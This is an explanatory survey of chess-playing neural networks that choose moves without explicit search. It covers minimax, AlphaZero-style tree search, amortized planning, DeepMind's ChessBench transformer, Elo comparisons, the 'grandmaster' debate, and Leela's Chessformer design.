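# Strong game play without explicit search: chess networks, internal look-ahead and one-step move choice by language models

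## What it means to play a game without search

Chess programs have traditionally chosen their moves by search. They generate positions that could arise over the next few turns, score them, and pick the first move that leads to the best result if the opponent also plays well. More recently, researchers have trained neural networks that play strong chess with almost no search. The network takes in the current position and outputs either a move or a score for each available move, and no program explores the positions that could follow. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) rate the best of these networks at up to human master strength. They avoid the word "grandmaster" because they think it claims more than the evidence supports.

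Strong play without search is slightly odd, because planning against an opponent seems like the kind of task where harder positions need more calculation, yet an ordinary trained network does the same amount for every position. Whether a network can plan against an opponent with a fixed amount of computation depends on what counts as search, and people use the word "searchless" for several different procedures.

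### Minimax and the size of the game tree

Suppose a player can choose between two moves, A and B. After A, the opponent has two replies, one leading to a position worth +3 to the player and the other to a position worth −5. After B, the replies lead to +1 and +2. A could lead to the best outcome, +3, but a competent opponent will choose the reply that leads to −5. B guarantees at least +1, so B is the better move.

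The rule at work is minimax: score each move by the worst reply to it, then take the move with the highest score.

max( min(+3, −5), min(+1, +2) ) = max(−5, +1) = +1

A ply is a turn by one player, so this tree is two plies deep. Chess players usually count a turn by each side as one "move", but some research papers use "move" for a ply, which causes confusion about how far ahead a program looks. The principal variation is the best line of play for both sides, in this case B followed by the reply worth +1.

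In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, Shannon (1950) worked out how much computation the rule would need in a real game. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so one turn by each side gives roughly a thousand continuations, and a 40-move game gives about 10^120. No machine can search them all. A practical program therefore stops after some number of plies and applies an evaluation function, a formula that scores the position. Shannon's illustrative formula counted 9 for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn, with small corrections for weak pawns and mobility. Such a formula gives badly wrong scores in the middle of an exchange. When White has just captured a queen, it scores White as a queen ahead, even if Black is about to recapture. Search compensates for the crude formula by playing out the exchange before scoring the position.

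Shannon also noted the converse, that with a perfect evaluation function a program would only have to score the position after each legal move and take the best one. Searchless chess more or less rests on this idea. Nim, in which players remove matches from piles, has such a function, and a machine built by 1950 used it to play perfectly. Shannon doubted that anyone would find a simple and exact function for chess. A large trained network can approximate the true value of a position far better than a count of pieces does, though it is neither simple nor exact.

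### Policy, value and Monte Carlo tree search

A policy network gives each legal move a probability, and a value network estimates the expected result from a position. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a DeepMind program whose single network produces both outputs. From a position s, the network computes move probabilities p and an estimate v of the final result, from −1 for a loss through 0 for a draw to +1 for a win.

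AlphaZero uses these outputs to guide a Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS). The search simulates many lines of play from the current position, favouring moves with few visits so far, a high policy probability and a high average value. The network scores the position at the end of each line, and the search includes that score in the average for every move in the line. When time runs out, AlphaZero chooses a move based on the visit counts at the top of the tree. If the policy output favours A in the small tree above, the first simulations try A. Once they find the reply worth −5, the search keeps returning to it because it selects the opponent's moves according to what is good for the opponent. A's average falls, and the search visits B more often.

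Good guidance lets a search focus on fewer, more promising positions. In the 2017 tests AlphaZero examined about 80 thousand chess positions a second and its opponent Stockfish about 70 million, yet AlphaZero won their match without losing a game. Stockfish belongs to an older family of engines that run minimax and skip hopeless branches. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) sorts the strongest chess systems into that family, the AlphaZero family (which includes the open-source Leela Chess Zero), and networks that play without search.

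Most of the searchless networks relevant here are transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer splits its input into tokens and holds a list of numbers for each. In every layer, a step called attention updates each token's list with information from the others, and a further step transforms each list separately. One run from input to output is called a forward pass. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies a version of Leela's network in which each of the 64 squares is a token and a forward pass has 15 layers.

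The number of layers in a network limits how many steps it can compute in sequence, but each layer can do many computations in parallel. A network could easily evaluate the tree with moves A and B by taking both minimums in parallel and then the maximum. A full tree four plies deep with 30 moves at each turn has 810,000 lines, and a network of ordinary size has no obvious way to represent them all, so whatever it computes instead has to be much more selective.

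### Paying for planning in advance

*Tutorial on amortized optimization* (Amos, 2022) covers problems of finding the solution y that minimizes some objective f(y; x) for each context x. An ordinary solver starts afresh every time x changes. An amortized method spreads out the work by training a model on many contexts, which then maps x straight to an approximate solution. In one of Amos's examples, a trained network took 0.4 milliseconds on a batch of problems that took 8 seconds to solve from scratch to the same quality. Amos writes about continuous solutions, while a chess move is a choice from a short list, but the idea carries over if x is the position, y is the move, and the slow solver is a search.

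The term comes from work on statistical inference, which means computing how probable various hidden causes are given some observations. Gershman and Goodman (2014), in *Amortized Inference in Probabilistic Reasoning*, observed that standard inference algorithms are memoryless, so answering the same question twice takes twice as much computation. They argued that people reuse earlier inferences. In one experiment, 146 participants guessed which officers in a military hierarchy had defected. When an easier question came before a harder one that contained it, answers to the two questions were correlated (0.28). When the order was reversed, the correlation disappeared.

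That kind of reuse is closer to keeping notes than to training a network. In machine learning, "amortized" came to describe the use of a learned function that goes directly from observation to answer. *Reinforcement Learning as Iterative and Amortised Inference* (2020) applied the distinction between step-by-step and amortized methods to systems that learn to act. Amortized planning applies the same idea to games. The developer does the planning during training, often by running a search on a very large number of positions, and the trained network approximates the result with little computation at play time.

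The approximation usually loses some accuracy. Researchers on inference use the term "amortization gap" for the error that remains because a network answers in one go, where a step-by-step method would have kept improving its answer. In chess, the comparable loss is the difference between the network's move and the move a long search would have found. The two approaches also have different requirements. *Deconfusing direct vs amortised optimization*, an essay written at the AI company Conjecture, points out that an MCTS program can play well from the rules and enough computing power, while an amortized player would need to see millions of games and then depends on how well its training generalizes.

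### Four degrees of "without search"

The procedure that takes the least compute runs the network once and plays the most probable move in its policy output. To choose the correct move in the small example, the network has to rank B above A directly.

The next procedure runs the network once per legal move, or about thirty times in a typical position. The program can make each legal move in turn and have the network score the resulting position, or it can feed in the current position together with each candidate move. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tried both, as well as a single policy output, for DeepMind's chess transformer in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*. In the small example, the network must output a score near −5 for the position after A, even though nothing bad has happened yet. The program outside the network compares only the first moves, so the score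 must already account for the opponent's reply. One could fairly call this a one-ply search, and Shannon described it as a strategy "operating one move deep". Still, Miłosz and colleagues and most others in the field count it as searchless, because the program examines no positions more than one move away.

Some networks also repeat computation internally, applying the same layers repeatedly before producing an output. A hard position can therefore receive more steps than an easy one, without an outside program generating any positions. *Going in circles is the way forward* (2020), a paper about vision, treats amortized and iterative inference as a continuum, with a single step from input to output at one extreme. Networks that repeat layers fall somewhere in the middle.

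In explicit search, a program outside the network builds a tree of future positions, evaluates them and compares the results before choosing a move. The search can continue for as long as the clock allows. Some methods are harder to classify, such as beam procedures that follow a few promising lines to a short fixed depth. When these generate positions beyond the first ply, it seems cleanest to class them as explicit search with a very small tree.

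A language model produces text one token at a time, running a forward pass for each token with all the earlier tokens as input. It can spread a plan over hundreds of passes if it writes out its analysis before moving, but it has little more than one pass if it must name the move immediately. This matters for oversight because people who monitor a model by reading its written reasoning have none to read when it answers in one step. If good planning can happen within that step, they would have to find it in the network's internal activity or infer it from the model's behavior.

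### Measuring strength

Comparisons among these procedures mostly use Elo ratings. The system gives each player a number and predicts results from the difference between two numbers. *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes* (2026), a study of classical chess, gives the standard formula for the expected score of player i against player j:

q = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(Rᵢ − Rⱼ)/400))

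A win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. A player rated 200 points above an opponent has an expected score of about 0.76 per game, which could mean 76 wins and 24 losses in a hundred games, or 52 wins and 48 draws. After each game, a player's rating changes in proportion to the difference between the actual and expected scores.

The expected-score formula uses only the difference between two players' ratings, so a player rated 2400 has the same expected score against one rated 2200 as a player rated 1800 has against one rated 1600. A rating therefore has meaning only within the pool of players that produced it, which makes ratings in the literature on chess networks hard to compare. Miłosz and colleagues note that the same DeepMind network has a rating of 2895 from blitz games against people on Lichess and 2299 from a tournament among engines.

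### Memory, heuristics, look-ahead and internal search

A rating also doesn't show how a player found its moves. A network that gives the right answer in one pass might have stored the position during training, be applying rules of thumb, or be computing something about future moves.

Storage is the easiest of these to rule out. Shannon considered a "dictionary" with the correct move for every position and dismissed it because it would need roughly 10^43 entries. Ruoss and colleagues counted how many of their test positions also occur in their network's training data. The overlap was 14.7% for boards from ordinary games, mostly from the first few moves, and only 1.33% for the starting boards of their puzzles. A network that solves most of the puzzles can't be looking them up, though the count doesn't show how closely the new positions resemble old ones.

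Heuristics are harder to exclude. A heuristic is a general rule that applies to the current board. Jenner and colleagues give the example of a knight fork, an attack on two pieces at once, which a network could learn to favour from its geometry alone. A network that combined thousands of such rules might play very good chess. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) treats the choice between learned planning and pattern matching as a key open question. Researchers try to answer it by choosing positions where heuristics ought to fail, such as puzzles that a smaller, weaker network gets wrong. This filter is sensible but imperfect, because the stronger network may just have better heuristics.

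Look-ahead means that the network represents specific future moves and uses them to choose the present one. Showing this takes evidence from inside the network. A probe, which is a small model trained to predict something from a network's internal numbers, or activations, can show that information about a later move is present, but not that the network uses it. To test that, researchers use activation patching, in which they replace one activation with the corresponding one from a slightly different position and measure how much the output changes. If the output depends heavily on the square where a piece will land two plies later, and much less on other squares, look-ahead becomes the better explanation. Jenner and colleagues report evidence of both kinds for Leela's network. A wrong move is weak evidence against look-ahead. For puzzles that a network fails, *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*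 (2025) examines whether look-ahead broke down or ran normally and was then overridden.

Internal search is a stronger claim than look-ahead because it requires the network to compare several future lines, whereas look-ahead may follow only one. In the small example, a network with internal search would represent the damaging reply to A as well as the replies to B, and choose by comparing them. An experimenter who erased the −5 reply from its activations should then see the output change to A. Jenner and colleagues studied single lines and state that they did not test for comparison between lines. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports largely parallel internal pathways for different candidate moves in a later Leela network. Such pathways would be expected from internal search, but also from heuristics that score each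 candidate separately, so the finding doesn't establish that the network searches.

People disagree about whether a network could carry out a serious search in a single pass. The essay *Deconfusing direct vs amortised optimization* argues that powerful internal search is difficult in a pass of fixed length with no loops and no support for branching. One commenter replied that nobody really knows what architecture such a search needs, and that the space of possible feed-forward networks is "surprisingly large and rich".

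## Training a network to imitate a search

A network that plays without search has to learn from something that already plays well. Ruoss and colleagues used an existing engine, Stockfish 16, to score a very large number of positions and trained a transformer to predict the scores. AlphaZero and Leela instead used a training loop in which a network and a search improve each other. In both cases, the search runs before the game and the network learns to predict its results.

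### The ChessBench dataset

Ruoss and colleagues took every position from 10 million games that people played on the chess site Lichess in February 2023. After removing duplicates, they had about 530 million positions. They ran Stockfish on each position for 50 milliseconds to get a state value, an estimate of how good the position is for the player to move. They then ran it for the same time on each legal move, which gave them 15.3 billion action values. On a single processor this would take about 8,864 days, or 24 years. They released the result as a public dataset called ChessBench.

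Each label contains the outcome of a search, and the network has to predict it without any of the positions that the search visited.

Stockfish gives its scores in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. Ruoss and colleagues converted them to win percentages with a standard formula from Lichess:

win% = 100 / (1 + exp(−0.00368208 × centipawns))

A level position gives 50%, an advantage of one pawn (+100) about 59%, and an advantage of three pawns (+300) about 75%. The curve flattens as the advantage grows. Going from +100 to +300 adds 16 points, while going from +800 to +1000 adds only 2.5, which seems reasonable because the player is probably winning in both cases. When Stockfish finds a forced checkmate, it reports the number of moves to mate instead of a centipawn score, and the researchers set these cases to 100%.

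They then divided the range from 0% to 100% into 128 equal bins, each about 0.78 points wide, and trained the network to output a probability for each bin. Any advantage above about thirteen pawns falls in the top bin, together with every forced mate, so the network can't distinguish a mate in three from a mate in five. It also has no record of its earlier moves, so it can switch between winning plans until the game ends in a draw. To work around this in play against people and bots, Ruoss and colleagues let their searchless player use a search engine, Stockfish, but only in easily won positions. If the five best moves all had predicted win percentages above 99% and Stockfish confirmed this, the program played the one Stockfish ranked highest.

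The network receives a position as 77 one-character tokens, 64 for the squares and 13 for the side to move, castling rights, en passant captures and move counters. This format leaves out earlier moves, so the network can't detect when a move would make a position occur for the third time, which allows a draw. The program outside the network checks for this and sets the value of any such move to 50%.

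The largest network has 16 layers and about 270 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. It trained for 10 million steps on batches of 4,096 examples, or about 2.7 passes through the dataset.

### Three prediction targets

The main networks predict action values. The input is a position s together with one legal move a, and the label is Stockfish's win percentage for that move. Training reduces the loss

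L = − Σₖ qₖ log P(zₖ | s, a)

where zₖ is the k-th bin, P is the probability that the network gives it, and qₖ is the weight that the label puts on it. To choose a move, the program runs the network once for each legal move. It works out the expected win percentage from each set of bin probabilities and plays the move with the highest:

move = argmaxₐ Σₖ zₖ P(zₖ | s, a)

Ruoss and colleagues set the weights with a method called HL-Gauss, which *Stop Regressing* (2024) tested on video games, chess and robot control. HL-Gauss centres a bell curve on the true value and gives each bin the area under its part of the curve. With the recommended standard deviation of 0.75 bins, a value in the middle of a bin puts about 50% of the weight on that bin, 23% on each neighbour and 2% on each of the next two. Giving the correct bin a weight of 1 and every other bin 0 would be simpler, but it would penalise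 a prediction that missed by one bin as much as one that missed by a hundred.

State-value networks take only a position as input. The loss has the same form, −Σₖ qₖ log P(zₖ | s), and the label comes from Stockfish's score for the position. To choose a move, the program makes each legal move in turn and runs the network on the resulting position s′. It is then the opponent's turn, so the program picks the move that leaves the opponent with the lowest expected value:

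move = argminₐ Σₖ zₖ P(zₖ | s′)

This also takes one run per legal move.

Behavioral cloning uses only the best move, a*, which is the move with Stockfish's highest action value. The network outputs a probability for each of 1,968 possible moves, and the loss is −log P(a* | s). The program runs the network once and plays the legal move with the highest probability:

move = argmaxₐ P(a | s)

Of the three players, only the cloning one chooses a move from a single forward pass. The main playing-strength result for the 270-million-parameter network comes from the action-value player, which needs about thirty passes per move.

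In all three cases the program supplies the list of legal moves. The cloning network still learns which moves are legal. Without the list, its top choice was legal on at least 99.5% of boards in each of three test sets. The action-value network's top choice was legal on at most 10.5% of boards, because its training data contains no illegal moves, so training never corrects the scores it gives them.

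### Which choices mattered

Ruoss and colleagues ran ablations, in which they changed one part of the setup at a time and retrained. Most of these used a network with 9 million parameters, data from one million games and a test of 1,000 puzzles. With that many puzzles, an accuracy of 83% has a margin of error of about 2.3 points, so small differences could be due to chance.

They compared the three targets on data from the same games and, in an appendix, on the same number of labels. The Elo figures below are relative to behavioral cloning in each tournament.

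| Target | Puzzle accuracy, same games | Elo, same games | Elo, same number of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action values | 83.3% | +492 | +252 |
| State values | 77.5% | +257 | +264 |
| Behavioral cloning | 65.7% | 0 | 0 |

When the networks learned from the same games, the one trained on action values clearly did best. It also had nearly thirty times as many labels, because a million games yield 1.6 billion action values but only about 55 million state values or best moves. When each network got 40 million labels, the action-value network's lead over the state-value network disappeared.

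Stockfish spends 50 milliseconds on each state value or action value, so the two targets do about equally well for a fixed amount of engine time. The first comparison therefore does not show that action values are inherently better to learn. They are mainly a way to get more labels out of the same games. Best-move labels take the most engine time, because finding the best move in ChessBench means scoring every legal move.

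Behavioral cloning stayed about 250 points behind even with equal data. Ruoss and colleagues think the labels contain too little information, since a best-move label is the same whether the second-best move is nearly as good or loses the queen. They suspect that training on the engine's full distribution over moves would close most of the gap, but they did not test this. Some of the gap may also come from extra computation at play time, because the two value players run the network about thirty times per move and the cloning player runs it once.

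The order of the two weaker targets may not be stable either. In *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion*, Ye, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained all three kinds of network on the same games, as baselines for another method. With 100,000 games, action values again came first, at 1521 Elo in their own pool, but cloning (1467) was far ahead of state values (1078). The state-value network gained only 50 points when the training set grew from 10,000 to 100,000 games, while the cloning network gained 392. State values may need more data to work well, or something may have gone wrong in that training run.

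More data and more parameters both improved play. When trained on only 10,000 games, networks with 7 million parameters or more began to overfit, meaning they kept improving on the training positions while getting worse on new ones. They did not overfit with 100,000 games or more. For networks trained on the full dataset, accuracy on a larger set of 10,000 puzzles rose from 88.9% with 9 million parameters to 94.5% with 136 million and 95.4% with 270 million.

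Better labels made no clear difference. When Stockfish had half a second per label, ten times the usual limit, the small network solved 83.3% of puzzles, against 84.0% with the usual limit. The network's size seems to be what limits accuracy here. The choice of loss also had a small effect. The network solved 82.0% of puzzles with HL-Gauss, 80.6% with labels that had all their weight on one bin, and 80.8% with ordinary regression. These differences are within the margin of error, though *Stop Regressing* also found HL-Gauss better than one-bin labels, with networks of up to 270 million parameters. Removing duplicate positions had a much larger effect. When common positions appeared in training as often as they do in real games, puzzle accuracy fell from 83.3% to 49.9%.

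Depth is most directly relevant to planning, since a search takes many steps in sequence. Ruoss and colleagues compared networks of 2 to 32 layers, making the deeper ones narrower so that all had the same number of parameters. Puzzle accuracy was 54.7% with 2 layers, 40.5% with 4, 79.5% with 8, 81.3% with 16 and 79.5% with 32. The low result for 4 layers suggests that single training runs are noisy, but the jump at 8 layers is large and fits the idea that good play takes several steps in sequence. The lack of any gain beyond 16 layers is harder to interpret, because a small network with 32 layers must have very narrow ones. A larger network might still benefit from more depth.

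### Does low overlap rule out memorization?

Ruoss and colleagues argue that almost every new game reaches positions the network never saw in training, and that this "rules out memorization as a possible explanation" for its play. As evidence, they report that 14.7% of test boards from ordinary games and 1.33% of those from puzzles also appear in the training data.

Memorization, in the sense of looking up stored positions, does not explain the results. About 133 of the 10,000 puzzles start from a board in the training data, and the largest network solves about 9,540. A rough storage calculation supports the same conclusion. Naming one of 128 bins takes seven bits, so the 15.3 billion labels would take up about 107 billion bits uncompressed. The network's 270 million parameters, at 32 bits each, hold fewer than 9 billion bits. The network is too small to store an uncompressed copy of the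 labels, so it has to exploit regularities in the data.

The higher overlap in ordinary games comes mostly from openings, where memory would be most useful. Ruoss and colleagues removed duplicates, so even the starting position came up only a handful of times in training. They think this makes memorization an unlikely explanation for the network's strong opening play. The argument is reasonable but less conclusive than the one about puzzles, because a large network can memorize some things after only a few exposures.

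However, an exact-match count treats a board as new even if it differs from a training position only in that one irrelevant pawn is a square further forward. Ten million games contain a huge number of knight forks and back-rank mates, so a network could solve a new puzzle because the puzzle closely resembles thousands of old ones. Whether this is generalization or a loose form of memory is partly a matter of taste, but it doesn't require planning. The overlap figures would be the same whether the network planned or relied on resemblance.

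The test positions also come from the same kind of source as the training positions, so high accuracy on them is weak evidence of skill in positions that people rarely reach. The small network plays much worse in Fischer random chess, which shuffles the starting pieces. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) examines a similar network on other unfamiliar boards.

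Ruoss and colleagues suggest that the network has learned an approximate version of Stockfish's value-estimation algorithm. Their results show that it approximates the algorithm's outputs, but training compares only outputs, and a network could produce similar ones by a completely different method.

### Learning from visit counts

AlphaZero began with random parameters and used no outside games. Silver and colleagues had it play against itself, running MCTS before every move, and trained the network on the results. The policy output learns to match π, the share of the search's visits that went to each move. The value output v learns to predict z, the final result of the game. The loss combines the two:

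l = (z − v)² − Σₐ πₐ log pₐ + c‖θ‖²

The last term discourages large parameters. Suppose that a search of the two-move example gives 15 of its 100 visits to A and 85 to B. If the network gave A a probability of 60% and B 40%, the policy term would be about 0.86. The term falls to its minimum, about 0.42, when the network gives A 15% and B 85%. Training therefore moves the network's probabilities toward the search's shares of visits, so the network learns which move the search visited more and by how much.

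A game result is a much noisier label than a Stockfish score. If a player reaches a winning position and blunders thirty moves later, the position still gets the label "loss", so the labels are accurate only when averaged over many similar positions. Leela's developers have added other training targets to help with this. In *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, Monroe and Chalmers (2024) trained a Leela-style network to predict the game result, the value estimate recorded during self-play, and an average of the estimates over roughly the next six positions. Another output predicts a flattened version of the visit distribution, which gives more weight to moves that the search considered but didn't favour. They report that extra targets like these speed up training.

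### Expert iteration

AlphaZero's network guides its search and learns from the results. In *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) called this kind of loop expert iteration and tested it on Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides with a chain of stones. The apprentice is a network that chooses moves in one pass, and the expert is a tree search. In each round, the apprentice plays against itself to produce positions, the expert searches from those positions, and a new apprentice trains on the expert's results. The new apprentice then guides the expert's search, making the expert stronger for the next round.

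Their first expert was a plain MCTS that ran 10,000 simulations per move and scored positions by playing them out at random. They trained one network on the move that the search chose and another on its visit shares, using 100,000 positions. The two networks predicted the search's choice about equally well, with error rates of 47.0% and 47.7%, but the one trained on visit shares was stronger by 50 ± 13 Elo. When two moves are about equally good, their visit counts are similar, so training on visit shares penalizes the network only slightly for confusing them and can focus on the choices that matter. This gives some support to Ruoss and colleagues' explanation for the weakness of behavioral cloning, although 50 points is much less than 250 and Hex is a different game from chess.

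Anthony and colleagues then added three more batches of 100,000 positions from the apprentice's own play. The network gained another 120 Elo and won 87 of 162 games against the search it had learned from. One forward pass now matched a search using 10,000 simulations, although a search that relies on random playouts is a fairly weak teacher.

To improve the teacher, they gave each move a bonus in the search based on the network's policy:

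bonus(a) = 100 × p(a) / (n(a) + 1)

Here p(a) is the network's probability for move a, and n(a) is the number of visits to that move so far. At first the bonus directs the search to moves the network favours. The bonus shrinks as visits add up, so the search relies more on its own results and can correct a bad suggestion. The guided search beat the plain one in 97% of games, while doubling the number of simulations in the plain search gave a win rate of only 56%. Over many rounds, later apprentices comfortably beat the experts from early in training.

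DeepMind independently developed the same loop for AlphaGo Zero, its Go program. AlphaGo Zero switched to a new network for self-play only if that network beat the previous best player by a margin of 55%. AlphaZero dropped this test and continually updated a single network.

Ruoss and colleagues say that their method is unlikely to produce a player much better than Stockfish, because Stockfish provides all the labels. Expert iteration has no such fixed limit, because the teacher improves along with the student. However, generating the games takes a lot of computation. AlphaZero used 5,000 specialised chips to play its games and only 64 to train the network.

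Leela's developers have avoided much of this computation by reusing old games. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, took games from an earlier self-play run, in which a network of 100 million parameters guided a search of 600 positions per move. They trained a new network of 191 million parameters on this fixed set, so the last stage was ordinary supervised learning, as with ChessBench. *Chessformer* reports that the new network surpassed the model that had generated its data, which probably means the old network without search. In early experiments, the type of network that guided the search hardly affected the results, and Monroe and colleagues concluded that the strength of the search-assisted teacher is far more important.

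Even a very strong search may be a poor thing to imitate for a network that will play without search. Miłosz and colleagues describe two mismatches. First, the visit counts used as training targets are only a rough guide to the move that gives a searchless player the best chance of winning. A sacrifice may be the best move for a program that can calculate the follow-up but a poor choice for one that will probably make a mistake two turns later. Second, the training positions come from games by players that used search, while a searchless player makes different mistakes and reaches positions that those games rarely contain. The Hex network's 120-point gain may partly come from reducing this second mismatch, since its extra data came from positions it had reached itself, but by then it also had four times as much data. Miłosz and colleagues try to remove both mismatches by training the network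 further on its own searchless games.

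## How strong chess networks are without search

DeepMind's largest chess transformer has a Lichess blitz rating of 2895 against people and 2299 against bots. *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024), the first version of the ChessBench paper, reported both ratings. It also reported a tournament in which each of seven programs played 400 games against every other.

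| Player | How it chooses a move | Tournament rating | Puzzle accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind transformer, 9M parameters | one run per legal move | 2007 | 85.5% |
| DeepMind transformer, 136M | one run per legal move | 2224 | 92.1% |
| DeepMind transformer, 270M | one run per legal move | 2299 | 93.5% |
| AlphaZero, policy only | one run | 1620 | 61.0% |
| AlphaZero, value only | one run per legal move | 1853 | 82.1% |
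| AlphaZero with search | 400 MCTS simulations | 2502 | 95.8% |
| Stockfish 16 | 50 ms of search per legal move | 2706 | 99.1% |

The largest transformer has the same rating in the tournament as against bots because the researchers set the tournament scale to make the two ratings equal. The tournament therefore adds information only about the rating differences between players.

AlphaZero's value network is about a tenth of the size of the 270M transformer and, used in the same way, is 446 Elo points weaker. With 400 simulations per move, AlphaZero is 203 Elo points stronger than the transformer. At that gap, the transformer would score about 24 points in a hundred games against it. In the revised paper, which uses the HL-Gauss loss, the transformer solves 95.4% of puzzles and AlphaZero with search solves 95.8%. Puzzle accuracy therefore understates the gap between them in whole games.

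The revised paper also tested Leela's networks. Ruoss and colleagues write there that Leela's networks reach higher ratings without search than their own do.

### The gap between people and bots

The two Lichess ratings are 596 points apart. If they were on one scale, the Elo formula would give

q = 1 / (1 + 10^(−596/400)) ≈ 0.97

so the network that plays people should score 97 points in a hundred games against the network that plays bots. They are the same network. The samples are fairly small, with 174 games in the human-only test and 228 in the other, but chance can't plausibly produce a gap of that size.

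Ruoss and colleagues suggest three causes. People tend to resign lost positions, while bots play on and give the network more chances to spoil a win. People and bots rarely play each other on Lichess, so the two sets of ratings may not be comparable. The network also makes occasional tactical mistakes, which bots may punish more severely than people do.

Stockfish's results suggest that a good part of the 596-point gap between the network's ratings against people and against bots comes from differences between the two player pools. The Stockfish setup in the table, which also labelled the training data, was rated 2713 against Lichess bots. It finished 407 points above the network in the tournament, so it would surely do at least as well against people as the network, which was rated 2895. Stockfish would then have a gap of at least 182 points too, which blunders or trouble finishing games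 could not plausibly explain. Rating the same setup only against people would test this directly, but the researchers tested only their largest network that way.

Decent evidence for the tactical mistakes also comes from players of National Master strength and above, who reviewed the network's games and found that most of its losses to bots were each due to a single tactical blunder. In one game it captured a pawn with its bishop and lost the bishop to a simple pawn advance. The reviewers described its style as aggressive, with sacrifices that were hard to answer even when unsound. In one game it sacrificed a piece without justification, according to Stockfish's evaluation, but the opponent missed the narrow path to an advantage and blundered six moves later. Unsound sacrifices like this should work much better against a person with a few minutes on the clock than against an engine.

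Resignations probably explain the least, because Stockfish already chose the program's moves once the predicted win percentage reached 99%, which corresponds to an advantage of about 12.5 pawns. The network could still go wrong when it was only a rook ahead, but a bot that played on in a hopeless position would mostly be playing against Stockfish.

### The "grandmaster" label

The international chess federation, FIDE, requires a rating of 2500 for the grandmaster title, along with other conditions, and players earn that rating in over-the-board games that last hours. *Skepticism About DeepMind’s “Grandmaster-Level” Chess Without Search*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argued that the network's Lichess blitz rating of 2895 might only barely correspond to that level. It estimated that Lichess ratings run 200 to 300 points above FIDE ratings for players of equal skill, and that the difference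 becomes hard to judge above a FIDE rating of about 2200. Magnus Carlsen's peak on Lichess is 500 points above his FIDE peak. Subtracting 300 points from the network's rating gives 2595, which is above the grandmaster threshold, but subtracting 500 gives 2395, which is below it.

The post also questioned whether the people who played the bot were typical for their rating. Lichess doesn't pair bots with people through its ordinary matchmaking, so a person has to look for the bot and challenge it. The researchers had recruited strong players to comment on the games, but had not published results of the network playing against those players.

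The DeepMind researchers replied in the comments that their bot had beaten a grandmaster 6–0 in blitz, played people of every level from beginner to grandmaster, and lost only 2 of 365 games. The post was then updated to accept, based on these unpublished results, that the bot was as good as described.

The reply makes it hard to argue that the bot was weak, but its exact rating is less certain, because the rating of a player who almost never loses depends heavily on a few results. The Elo formula would put the bot about 900 points above its average opponent if the other 363 games were all wins, but about 590 points above if 20 of them were draws.

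The grandmaster label seems fair for Lichess blitz. *Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) gives the median grandmaster's blitz rating on the site as 2730, 165 points below the network's. It is less clear whether the label also holds for classical chess. The 270M network averaged about 57 milliseconds per move in a timing test and would choose the same move if it had an hour, while a person plays considerably better with an hour than with a few seconds. Miłosz and colleagues point out that nobody has evaluated any of these networks at classical time controls, which they think would be necessary to settle the claim.

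The program that earned the Lichess rating of 2895 also had some outside help, from Stockfish in won games and from the separate check for repetitions. That check covers only the next move, so the network could still reach a position where the opponent could force a repetition. The program chose its first five moves in each game with a little randomness, partly so that opponents couldn't win by replaying the same game. Stockfish's help means the rating isn't strictly a searchless result, but it probably didn't add much, since it came only when the game was nearly over.

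Ruoss and colleagues dropped "Grandmaster-level" from the title of the revised paper, and they say that the claim currently holds only against human opponents. In the first version, they had also called their program the strongest chess engine without explicit search, to the best of their knowledge, which is hard to reconcile with the later results for Leela.

There is much less evidence from games against people for Leela's networks. Lin and colleagues call the policy network of Leela's BT4 model grandmaster-level and report that it won all five games against a person rated above 2100. A player rated 2300 has an expected score of 0.76 against one rated 2100, and would win five games in a row about a quarter of the time if there were no draws. The result is therefore compatible with grandmaster strength, but also with considerably weaker play. Jenner and colleagues guess that the Leela policy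 network has a FIDE rating of around 2400, but warn that its rating is tricky to estimate.

### Leela's networks and the Chessformer design

Two weeks after the first version of DeepMind's paper appeared, the team behind Leela Chess Zero (Lc0) published a comparison of its own networks with DeepMind's 270M transformer on Lichess puzzles rated between 2200 and 2800 (Lc0, 2024). Using DeepMind's method of one run per legal move, the newest Leela networks solved clearly more puzzles than the transformer. The Leela network BT4 also beat DeepMind's score using only its policy output, which takes a single run to choose a move.

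The team took DeepMind's accuracies from a chart in the paper and ran its own networks on its own selection of puzzles, so a small difference would not have meant much. It also did not compare the networks in games. But the revised DeepMind paper supports the conclusion, and DeepMind's researchers had no reason to favour Leela.

Part of Leela's advantage comes from how its newer networks represent the board. The older ones were convolutional, like AlphaZero's. Each layer passed information only between neighbouring squares, so information about a bishop on a1 needed seven layers to reach h8. Lc0's *Transformer Progress* (2024) says that the older networks failed to recognise ideas involving squares that are far apart. A transformer can connect any two squares in a single layer, but it needs a way to represent where they are relative to each other.

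DeepMind's transformer reads the board as a line of text and learns how to represent each place in the line. Monroe and colleagues argue that formats like this fit the geometry of chess badly and may hold a network back. Their Chessformer uses 64 tokens, one for each square. Each token records which piece is on the square now and which were there in the previous seven positions. Chessformer therefore has some information about recent repetitions, unlike DeepMind's network.

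Chessformer's other main change is the geometric attention bias. In an ordinary transformer, the attention from square i to square j depends on how well two vectors match, qᵢ computed from the first square's token and kⱼ from the second's. Chessformer adds a term that depends on the whole position:

score(i, j) = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d + bᵢⱼ(position)

Here d is the length of the vectors. To compute b, the network compresses the board into a short list of numbers. Each attention head, one of the parallel units that make up an attention layer, turns this list into weights for a set of 64 × 64 templates. The weighted sum of the templates gives a bias for every pair of squares.

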